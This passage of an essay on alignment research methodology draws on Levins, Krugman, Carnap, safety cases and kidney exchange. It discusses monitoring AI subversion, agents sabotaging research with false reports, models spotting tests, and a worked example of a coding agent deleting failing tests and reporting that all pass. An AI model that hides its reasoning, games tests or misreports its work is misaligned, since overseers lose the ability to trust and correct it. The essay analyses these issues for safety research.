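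Krugman's account supports two readings of the delay. He says economists in the 1950s lacked the necessary modelling tricks, but later writes that someone could apparently have produced the 1989 model just as easily in 1955. If the tricks were missing, the demand for exactness kept economists from working on a good idea for thirty years. Otherwise, someone could have saved the idea with a very crude model, without economists loosening their standards. Krugman concludes that progress may unavoidably involve losing some knowledge for a while, and he isn't sure that better theory would have led to much better policy.

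### Generality, realism and precision

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins argued that biologists have to simplify their models and can't maximise generality, realism and precision (exact equations and numbers) all at once. A faithful model of several species evolving together might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Computers of the time couldn't solve the equations, and Levins thought the answer would be meaningless to people anyway.

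| What biologists sacrifice | Example in biology | A similar case in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Forecasts for one population of fish | Google DeepMind's test of detectors for harmful prompts |
| Realism | Predator and prey equations that ignore time lags | Theorems about ideal agents |
| Precision | The claim that uncertain environments favour adaptable species | Wentworth's warning that AI will learn to look good |

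Levins preferred to sacrifice precision. His main example concerns how wide a range of conditions a species will evolve to live in. Suppose a specialist insect leaves nine offspring in wet conditions and one in dry conditions, while a generalist leaves four in either. If every insect moves through equal numbers of wet and dry patches, the specialist averages five offspring to the generalist's four. But if wet and dry years alternate, the specialist's numbers multiply by 9 × 1 = 9 every two years and the generalist's by 4 × 4 = 16. So variation in space can favour specialists, while uncertainty over time favours generalists. This result applies to a great many species, though it doesn't predict how adaptable any real insect will be.

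A result like this might depend on a false assumption in the model, so Levins derived it from three models with different false assumptions. One of them represented the genes involved, which the others ignored. When such models agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He also gave an example of a result that changes with the model. In a standard equation for population growth, species that breed faster have smaller populations on average, partly because the equation also makes them crash faster when they are overcrowded. Adding a term for deaths from predators can reverse this. If the environment can support 1,000 animals and predators kill 20% of them a year, a growth rate of 40% gives a stable population of 500, while a rate of 80% gives 750.

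Alignment theorists could use the same test. Turner and Tadepalli did something like it when they dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally and still reached a similar conclusion about power-seeking. Agreement between models is much weaker evidence, though, if they all share the same mistake.

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that there can't be a necessary trade-off between generality, realism and precision, because the three don't always vary independently. For example, adding predators to a population model makes it more realistic and can also make it more general, because the new model still covers populations without predators when their number is set to zero.

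Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that his claim was about the best models available, which people can improve in generality, realism or precision only by making them worse in another of the three. He had never denied that a bad model can be improved in all three at once. He also asked why, if adding terms always helped, anyone would ever stop adding them.

He also showed how extra detail can make a model less realistic. The claim that plants need nutrients is vague but true. A model that includes zinc and magnesium but no other nutrients is more specific, but it implies that nitrogen doesn't matter. The same thing could happen in alignment. A model in which a shutdown button is the only means of correction is more exact than the claim that an AI may resist correction, but it leaves out retraining.

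Later philosophers have mostly kept the trade-off as a practical limit. Jay Odenbaugh's *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003) argues that Orzack and Sober's objection fails, and stresses that Levins was writing about complex systems and researchers with severe limitations. Michael Weisberg, in *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), reads Levins mainly as justifying the use of several idealised models side by side. Collin Rice, in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* (2025), thinks the debate has paid too little attention to practical trade-offs, such as the one between experiment and applicability. He says that the best way to handle this trade-off depends heavily on context and that it isn't a strict theoretical limit.

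If so, Levins's argument doesn't prove that exact work on alignment must be unrealistic. But it does give a reason to distrust any single model presented as exact, realistic and true of every agent.

### Einstein, Shannon and string theory

In a comment on Altair's *Agent foundations*, a defender of theory listed concepts that came from philosophical or mathematical thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments, Claude Shannon's information theory, Turing machines, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be made of an "aperiodic crystal", a structure whose pattern doesn't repeat.

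The critic objected that people forget the theories that failed. The defender replied that people forget failed experiments too, and that counting failures ignores how valuable the successes are. If one theory in a thousand changes a whole science, the other 999 may have been worth the effort. But this argument supports work on agent foundations only if that work has a reasonably high chance of success, which a list of famous successes can't show.

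The critic also argued that forgotten experiments are different from forgotten theories. Experiments can show that an idea is wrong, so discarded ideas are a sign that science is working. Someone who never compares a theory with anything outside mathematics can go on proving theorems about the wrong subject forever. The difference is real, but the work on sparse autoencoders shows that experimenters can also put off the test that matters. Altair replied that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have such a theory, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

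The critic added that most of the examples are philosophy and only some are mathematics. Schrödinger's prediction needed very little mathematics, and Einstein's best-known thought experiment on simultaneity doesn't need much either. Lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, and someone standing beside the track, halfway between the strikes, sees the flashes together. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the front flash and away from the rear one, so she sees the front one first. If light travels at the same speed for both people, they must disagree about whether the strikes were simultaneous. Einstein made progress by asking exactly what "at the same time" means, which supports the case for deconfusion. He could rely on the speed of light because physicists already had a well-tested theory of electromagnetism, and they later tested his conclusions too.

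Shannon's work is a better precedent for formal research. Suppose a telephone line corrupts 11% of the binary digits people send over it. In 1948 Shannon proved that engineers could make errors as rare as they liked while sending up to about half a digit of real information for every digit transmitted. Engineers had assumed that they could make errors rarer only by sending ever more slowly. Shannon didn't provide a practical way to reach his limit, and engineers took until the 1990s to get close, but they knew the target and could measure how far they were from it.

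In a dialogue about how fields acquire a shared framework, Alex Altair and Elizabeth discuss whether agent foundations could acquire one. Altair expects someone to publish a definition so convincing that everyone adopts it, as happened with Shannon's. Elizabeth asks whether reducing confusion is useful if it doesn't predict anything. Altair thinks it mostly speeds research up, but concedes that people can feel less confused while their beliefs make no sense. One safeguard is to check whether separate attempts at a definition agree. Several mathematicians defined what it means to calculate something by following a procedure, and their definitions were either equivalent to Turing's or covered only part of what his did. Theorists of agency haven't reached that kind of agreement, and Altair says agent foundations isn't reducing anyone's confusion yet.

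Another critic thought string theory was the fairer comparison. String theorists try to explain all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings, and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has criticised them for working on things nobody can test. The critic said agent foundations has the same fault, because its researchers reason about idealised superintelligent systems just as string theorists reason about extreme energies. Altair answered that he was trying to understand agency in general. He accepted that some work in the field is about such systems, but said most isn't.

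Comparing agent foundations to string theory is too generous to agent foundations in one way, because agent theorists have no established theory to match. String theorists have to reproduce quantum theory and general relativity, which make extremely accurate predictions, so they can reject many ideas without a new experiment. The comparison is too harsh in another way, because agent theorists will probably get evidence from experiments. Strings should become visible only at energies probably about a million billion times higher than those in the largest particle accelerator, and nobody expects to reach them, whereas AI developers are building more capable agents every few months. However, the evidence may come from the same systems that agent theorists wanted to understand beforehand.

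### Kidney exchange

Economists have also used abstract theorems to build working kidney exchanges. A patient with kidney failure may have a spouse who is willing to donate a kidney but has the wrong blood type. Two such couples can sometimes swap donors.

In 1974 Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published a paper about an imaginary market in which everyone owns a house and may prefer somebody else's. In one solution, which they credited to David Gale, each person points at the owner of the house they like best. At least one circle always forms. The people in it trade houses and leave, and the others start again. No group could do better by trading only among themselves, and Alvin Roth later proved that nobody can gain by lying about which house they want.

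In 2004 Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver applied this to kidneys, with each patient's willing donor taking the place of the house. Surgeons pointed out that a donor might back out after their partner had received a kidney. Hospitals therefore wanted to do all the operations in a swap at the same time, and a three-way swap takes six. The economists then worked out how to arrange as many two-way swaps as possible, and helped surgeons in New England set up an exchange.

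The mathematics was useful because it could find swaps that gave more patients a kidney. Suppose couple A can swap only with B, B with A or C, C with B or D, and D only with C. A hospital that notices B and C first will arrange two transplants and leave the patients in A and D without a kidney. Matching A with B and C with D gives all four patients one. With hundreds of couples, nobody could find the best arrangement by hand.

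Defenders of theory can fairly cite Shapley and Scarf's model, which had no practical purpose but helped save lives thirty years later. But Roth and his colleagues had advantages that alignment theorists lack. They could measure success by counting transplants, and surgeons could tell them which assumptions were wrong. The kidney exchange also runs the procedure that the theorems describe. AI developers don't build their systems to match the agents in theorems, although under Kosoy's Plan A they would.

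### Working without the system in question

Akerlof's argument is the easiest to apply to alignment, because the pressures he describes don't depend on whether researchers have data. But those pressures may favour different work in the two fields. Economists have long given mathematical models high status, whereas in alignment a good benchmark score may now help a career more than a theorem does.

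Krugman's story applies less well to alignment. Economists could return to Rosenstein-Rodan's idea because poor countries and factories were still there to study. Krugman gives a similar example from weather forecasting. Folk wisdom held that certain clouds meant a storm was coming, but meteorologists mostly ignored the look of the sky until 1919, when Norwegian scientists found that cloud shapes and heights were a good guide to how storms develop. The delay was unfortunate, but meteorologists could still study the clouds afterward. If alignment researchers set aside a correct warning because they can't model it, they may not get a second chance to study it.

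Unrealistic models are also harder to defend when there is no system to observe. Levins noted that biologists who sacrifice realism expect to learn from how nature departs from their equations. In Krugman's favourite example, the meteorologist Dave Fultz put a pan of water on a slowly rotating turntable, heated the rim and filmed aluminium flakes moving in the water. He had left out oceans, mountains and a hemisphere, and still got steady winds, shifting storms and something like the jet stream. People could see that his pan was a good model because they already knew what the weather looked like. Alignment theorists can compare their models with today's AI systems, but not yet with the systems that worry them most.

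## Whether the failure can be avoided

Researchers have to know which concept is the right one before they can formalise it. But defenders of formal work recommend it partly because people are too confused about agency to tell good questions from bad ones. This is circular, because researchers need the understanding they hope to get from a definition before they can choose what to define. It is also the strongest reason to think they can't avoid studying the wrong things, since no change in funding or habits would give them that understanding.

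In a comment on riceissa's post on the case for HRAD, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that it is hard for researchers to say what becoming less confused will look like while they are still confused. He also expected them to learn from the mathematics that some of their high-level concepts were the wrong ones. If he is right, they can't fully check their concepts before they do the mathematics.

But people can often start defining something before they understand it well. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) gives the example of Eris, an icy object more massive than Pluto. When astronomers discovered it, they couldn't say whether it was a tenth planet, because they had no accepted definition of a planet. But they had a catalogue of objects with known sizes and orbits, so they could see how any proposed definition would sort them. The definition they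 chose excluded both Eris and Pluto.

Alignment researchers can escape the circle in the same way if they can recognise enough clear cases in advance, as Shah's readers recognised that a twitching robot has no goals. This is harder for the systems that worry them most, those much more capable than people, because an observer might not be able to tell whether such a system was behaving well.

### Working backwards from a plan

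Researchers can choose questions by working backwards from the outcome they want. Orthogonal, an agent foundations organisation announced in 2023, starts with a story about how humanity might survive very powerful AI, asks what each step requires, and studies only that. This guards against streetlighting, because ease alone is not a reason to study a question.

In Orthogonal's plan, researchers first write a goal entirely in mathematics, such that an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power would do good things if it pursued that goal. They then design a real machine that pursues it well enough. They avoid ordinary words in the goal because an AI would have to interpret them, and its interpretation might change as it learned. Neither step requires knowing what GPT-4 wants or what shape human values have, so Orthogonal considered such questions distractions.

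The method produces useful questions only if the plan is sound. One critic argued that people's and AI systems' understanding of the world would keep changing, so a fixed goal would gradually stop fitting and developers would have to keep correcting their systems. If that is right, someone could work backwards from Orthogonal's plan without making a mistake and still end up with useless questions. Orthogonal itself expected the plan to fail in most possible futures. Developers have since trained much more capable successors to GPT-4, so one of the more urgent questions now seems to be what goals such models have.

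Researchers can reduce this risk by starting from several plans and favouring the questions they share. If three plans each have a 10% chance of being the one people eventually use, a question that matters to all three has a 30% chance of being useful, compared with 10% for a question that matters to only one.

Vanessa Kosoy's grades of result are plans of this kind, and she agreed in a comment on riceissa's post that a high-level plan helps to focus research. Some HRAD problems overlap with her own research. She thought that one of these, embedded agency, was important because human values are probably embedded in the world to some extent, and that an agent's reasoning about itself would also matter if powerful AI turns out to need it. Her view is some evidence that these problems matter outside MIRI's plans, although she and MIRI belong to the same small community and may share mistakes.

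### Mathematics that people expect to throw away

Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on LessWrong, has suggested using mathematics informally, for provisional sketches. A researcher writes down a small model to find out what an idea implies, expecting to discard it afterwards. The arithmetic that exposed the flaws in utility indifference is a good example, since nobody has to believe a real AI will contain the formula.

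Yudkowsky expects that even in successful research, most of the complicated technical detail won't carry over to real systems. In a passage that riceissa quotes, he says that the techniques people can use in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores that take about three paragraphs to explain. He thinks the theory helps mainly by stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are unsolved.

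Researchers who plan to discard a model have less reason to defend it, so this approach should reduce the confirmation bias that worried Chris Leong. It should also make them less likely to confuse a formal concept with the one it was meant to capture. But they may not stick to the plan, because they can no longer discard a model once other people have built on it, and few researchers are hired for models they have abandoned.

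Writing down test cases before building the model would help. Soares and colleagues did something like this when they listed five requirements for the shutdown agent and then reported that their best candidate failed. If they had chosen the requirements afterwards, they could easily have chosen ones the candidate met.

### Starting from existing minds

In 2020 Ngo preferred cognitive science to logic, which suggests a different remedy. Researchers would first study how existing minds plan, form habits and change their goals, and would formalise the patterns later, if at all.

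This makes researchers less likely to drop a question because it doesn't fit the mathematics. For example, a smoker may sincerely want to quit and still light a cigarette. Under a theory that assumes consistent preferences, this is an error to set aside, whereas a psychologist can study when it happens and what makes it less likely. An AI system that follows its instructions in short tasks but not in long ones might be easier to understand if researchers studied it as a psychologist would.

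Brains and language models differ in many ways, though, so a pattern in one may not appear in the other. Psychologists also have their own easy measures, such as questionnaires, and can spend years on results that don't hold up. Bensinger thought the mathematical route could also produce better informal descriptions of reasoning. Ngo said he didn't know how far HRAD researchers would disagree with him. Choosing between the two routes would be easier if researchers had tried both on the same question and compared the results.

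### Asking theories for predictions about present systems

Another proposal is that every theory of agency should yield a testable prediction about existing systems. A theory's supporters would then have to name an observation that would count against it, which should stop them from relying on a proof that has nothing to do with real AI. The researchers who predicted a fractal inside small transformers have already met this standard.

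A bad theory can also make a successful prediction if the predicted result was likely anyway. Suppose a theory predicts that a chatbot will usually prefer a large reward to a small one. The chance of this is 99% if the theory is true and 95% if it is false. A successful test then multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A more surprising prediction, with a 90% chance of success if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false, would multiply the odds by 18 if it succeeded. Reviewers would therefore need to ask how likely each result would have been if the theory were false.

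Fernand0, who dismisses the call for empirical grounding as a compromise, can reasonably say that a young theory may not have predictions yet. A milder rule would let researchers delay testing a theory but require them to describe the test. Ngo's argument with Yudkowsky about consequentialism might have gone better under this rule, because Ngo could have learned what the theory ruled out before anyone had to test it.

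### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that such arguments come from safety-critical industries. The writer of a safety case starts with the claim that the system is safe and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. A researcher can then check whether a result is relevant by asking which claim it supports.

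In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
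- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The claims about tests and internal use depend heavily on the claim about reasoning. If a model could hide its reasoning, it might recognise the tests and leave no sign of its plans. A theory of when a model has to reveal its plans in its written reasoning would therefore be very useful here, even if it was abstract. A theorem that supports none of the four claims is irrelevant to this argument, though it might be relevant to a different safety case.

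Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute used a similar approach in 2025. They sketched a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate, and would have to show that it had become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that it would stay honest in use, and that a few errors wouldn't be disastrous. Whether good debaters are mostly honest is a question for theorists, and the sketch gives them a reason to study it and shows what would follow from an answer.

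OpenAI began to adopt safety cases for training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Two months later, *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that OpenAI had introduced safety cases.

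OpenAI's September guidelines include a check that could catch some irrelevant research. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says that someone outside the training team has to write a dissent looking for flaws in the safety case, and the team has to answer it. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing the affected runs if a new problem undermines the safety case. A dissenter may find it easier than the team does to notice that the team has measured the wrong thing, especially if the team has spent months improving the measure.

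These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own procedures, and the company says it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls them a good list to aim for but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about the habit of listing risks. A list can't include a danger nobody has thought of, and researchers who worked only on listed risks would have no reason to look for others.

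The claims in a safety case also contain words such as "honest" and "subversion". The argument can show that an exact account of honesty would be useful, but researchers still need a way to tell a good account from a bad one.

### Carnap's tests and an honest coding agent

Rudolf Carnap, a twentieth-century philosopher of science and logic, used "explication" for the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one. He wanted the new concept to do well on four tests, which Pinder illustrates with the replacement of "warmer", in the sense of how things feel, by temperature:

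- Similarity: the new concept can do the old one's work in most cases. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature.
- Exactness: explicit rules say how to use it. People can measure temperature with a thermometer.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people state general laws or prove theorems. Temperature appears in the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume.
- Simplicity: the rules and laws are as simple as possible.

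The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, stresses that passing each test is a matter of degree. Even similarity to the old concept allows exceptions. Biologists, for example, were right to stop counting whales as fish. Before defining anything, researchers should use examples and informal explanations to say which uses of the old concept they want to keep. They can also revise the definition as often as they like, which is Carnap's best answer to the circularity problem, because they need only enough understanding to choose a first definition and notice where it goes wrong.

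Honesty in AI systems is a good test case. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. A researcher might therefore try to define honesty for a coding agent that reports on its own work, leaving aside other uses of the word.

If we define an honest agent simply as one that says only true things, we count honest mistakes as dishonesty. For example, an agent might run a program's tests with a faulty tool, which shows that they all passed when some failed. If the agent repeats this result to the user, it says something false by mistake.

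The obvious revision is that an honest agent says only what it believes. This handles the faulty tool but fails in another case. Suppose the program has 100 tests and three fail. The agent deletes those three, runs the other 97 and reports, "All the tests pass." It believes this, and the remaining tests do pass, but the report badly misleads the user.

A further revision adds a condition about the user. For each question on an agreed list, the report must not move the user's estimate further from the agent's own:

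|user's estimate after − agent's estimate| ≤ |user's estimate before − agent's estimate|

One question might be whether the program would pass all 100 original tests. The agent's estimate is 1%. The report raised the user's estimate from 60% to 98%. The report is dishonest because it widened the gap between the two estimates from 59 percentage points to 97. If the agent had admitted deleting the tests, the user's estimate would have fallen to nearly zero.

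An adequate definition needs both conditions, because an agent can meet the condition about the user by lying. Suppose an agent is 70% sure its program works and knows that the user always subtracts 20 points from its claims. If it says it is 90% sure, the user settles on 70%, and there is no gap between the agent's confidence and the user's.

| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
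|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says only true things | Low: it condemns honest mistakes | High if people can check the facts | Easy to score, but confuses honesty with knowledge | High |
| Says only what it believes | Medium: it allows misleading truths | Low until someone can measure an AI's beliefs | Lets researchers study honesty and knowledge separately | Medium |
| Says only what it believes, and doesn't mislead on listed questions | High for reports on work | Also requires a list of questions and the user's estimates | Covers deception by selective reporting | Low |

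The final definition is much closer to what people mean by honesty, but it is much harder to use. Researchers can test whether an agent's statements are true using a benchmark with an answer key, but to apply the final definition they need to know what the agent believes, and nobody has a fully reliable way to find out. A consistent liar would pass a test that repeats a question and checks whether the answer stays the same. The definition also allows an agent to keep silent about the deleted tests, so developers would need a separate rule about what it must report.

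The exercise suggests how researchers drift from the question they started with. Pinder notes that Carnap's readers usually think he put fruitfulness first, and describes another kind of explication that puts similarity to the ordinary concept first. A researcher who valued fruitfulness most, and measured it by publishable results, would probably choose the definition based on true statements. Utility maximisation may have become popular for the same reason, since it supports many theorems but is a poor match for the ordinary idea of pursuing a goal. In alignment, similarity usually deserves more weight, because people were first worried about goals or lies in the ordinary sense.

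### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson complained in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder thinks people usually quote Strawson's complaint without the argument behind it. Strawson pointed out that people use everyday concepts for many purposes, including judging character and arguing in court, while scientific concepts have narrower purposes. He also thought that solving a philosophical puzzle requires showing which step in the reasoning is wrong and why it seemed right. An exact concept with a narrower purpose may not help us do either.

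This objection applies to the definition of honest reporting. When people ask whether a powerful AI is honest, they also want to know whether it would tell the truth when lying would help it and nobody could find out. An agent's perfect score on reports about software tests might not provide much evidence that it would.

Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is ambiguous. One example comes from his work on evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. When scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, they may mean that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before, or that the hypothesis is now probable enough to pass some threshold. Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible principles about confirmation imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to principles that used different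 meanings of "confirms".

The same ambiguity could cause trouble in a safety case. Suppose a set of tests raises the probability that a model is safe from 20% to 50%. The tests confirm that the model is safe in the sense that they make it more probable, but a developer who required 99% confidence should not release it. Carnap's distinction changes the question slightly, from whether the tests make safety more probable to whether they make it probable enough, and the second question is the one that matters. Similarly, when OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, readers also need to know how strong that evidence has to be.

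Strawson's objection applies to only some definitions. Researchers can reduce the risk through what Pinder calls partial explication, which means introducing an exact concept while keeping the old one. For example, they could score a coding agent's honesty by the formal definition and separately ask experienced programmers, who had seen everything the agent did, whether its reports were honest. Where the two disagreed, either the definition or the programmers' judgement would need revising. Everyday judgements are sometimes wrong, as when a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature.

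### When tests on present systems become a distraction

Most of these remedies depend on cases that people can examine now, which could pull research away from future systems. Suppose one team studies why coding agents delete tests, and another studies whether an AI would stay honest if it understood its overseers well enough to lie without being caught. The first team will have data within a week. If funders require every theory to make a prediction about present systems, Wentworth's selection process will favour the first team, even if the second team's question matters more.

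GPT-6.1 Astra shows how quickly results can go out of date. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal*, whose report thezvi quotes, that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier. Anyone who had measured GPT-6 Astra's honesty and assumed the next version would be at least as honest would have been wrong. If results don't always carry over from one version to the next, they are a poor guide to a system several generations later.

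The best reply is that researchers can choose tests of current models that show how behaviour changes as models become more capable. They could measure honesty across many models of increasing ability, or pair a capable model with people who know less about the subject than it does and have experts check its answers afterwards. If the model misleads people more often when they are less able to catch it, that is a warning about systems that nobody can check. A safety case could also have to explain why a result should hold for the next model, which would give the dissenter a specific claim to dispute. Testing did reveal the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before its release.

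This reply is weaker if models can tell when they are being tested. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track this ability and set limits on it. More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, so the results may become less informative as the danger grows. A funder worried about this might reserve some money for questions that nobody can test yet, and ask applicants only to describe what behaviour in a future system would prove them wrong.
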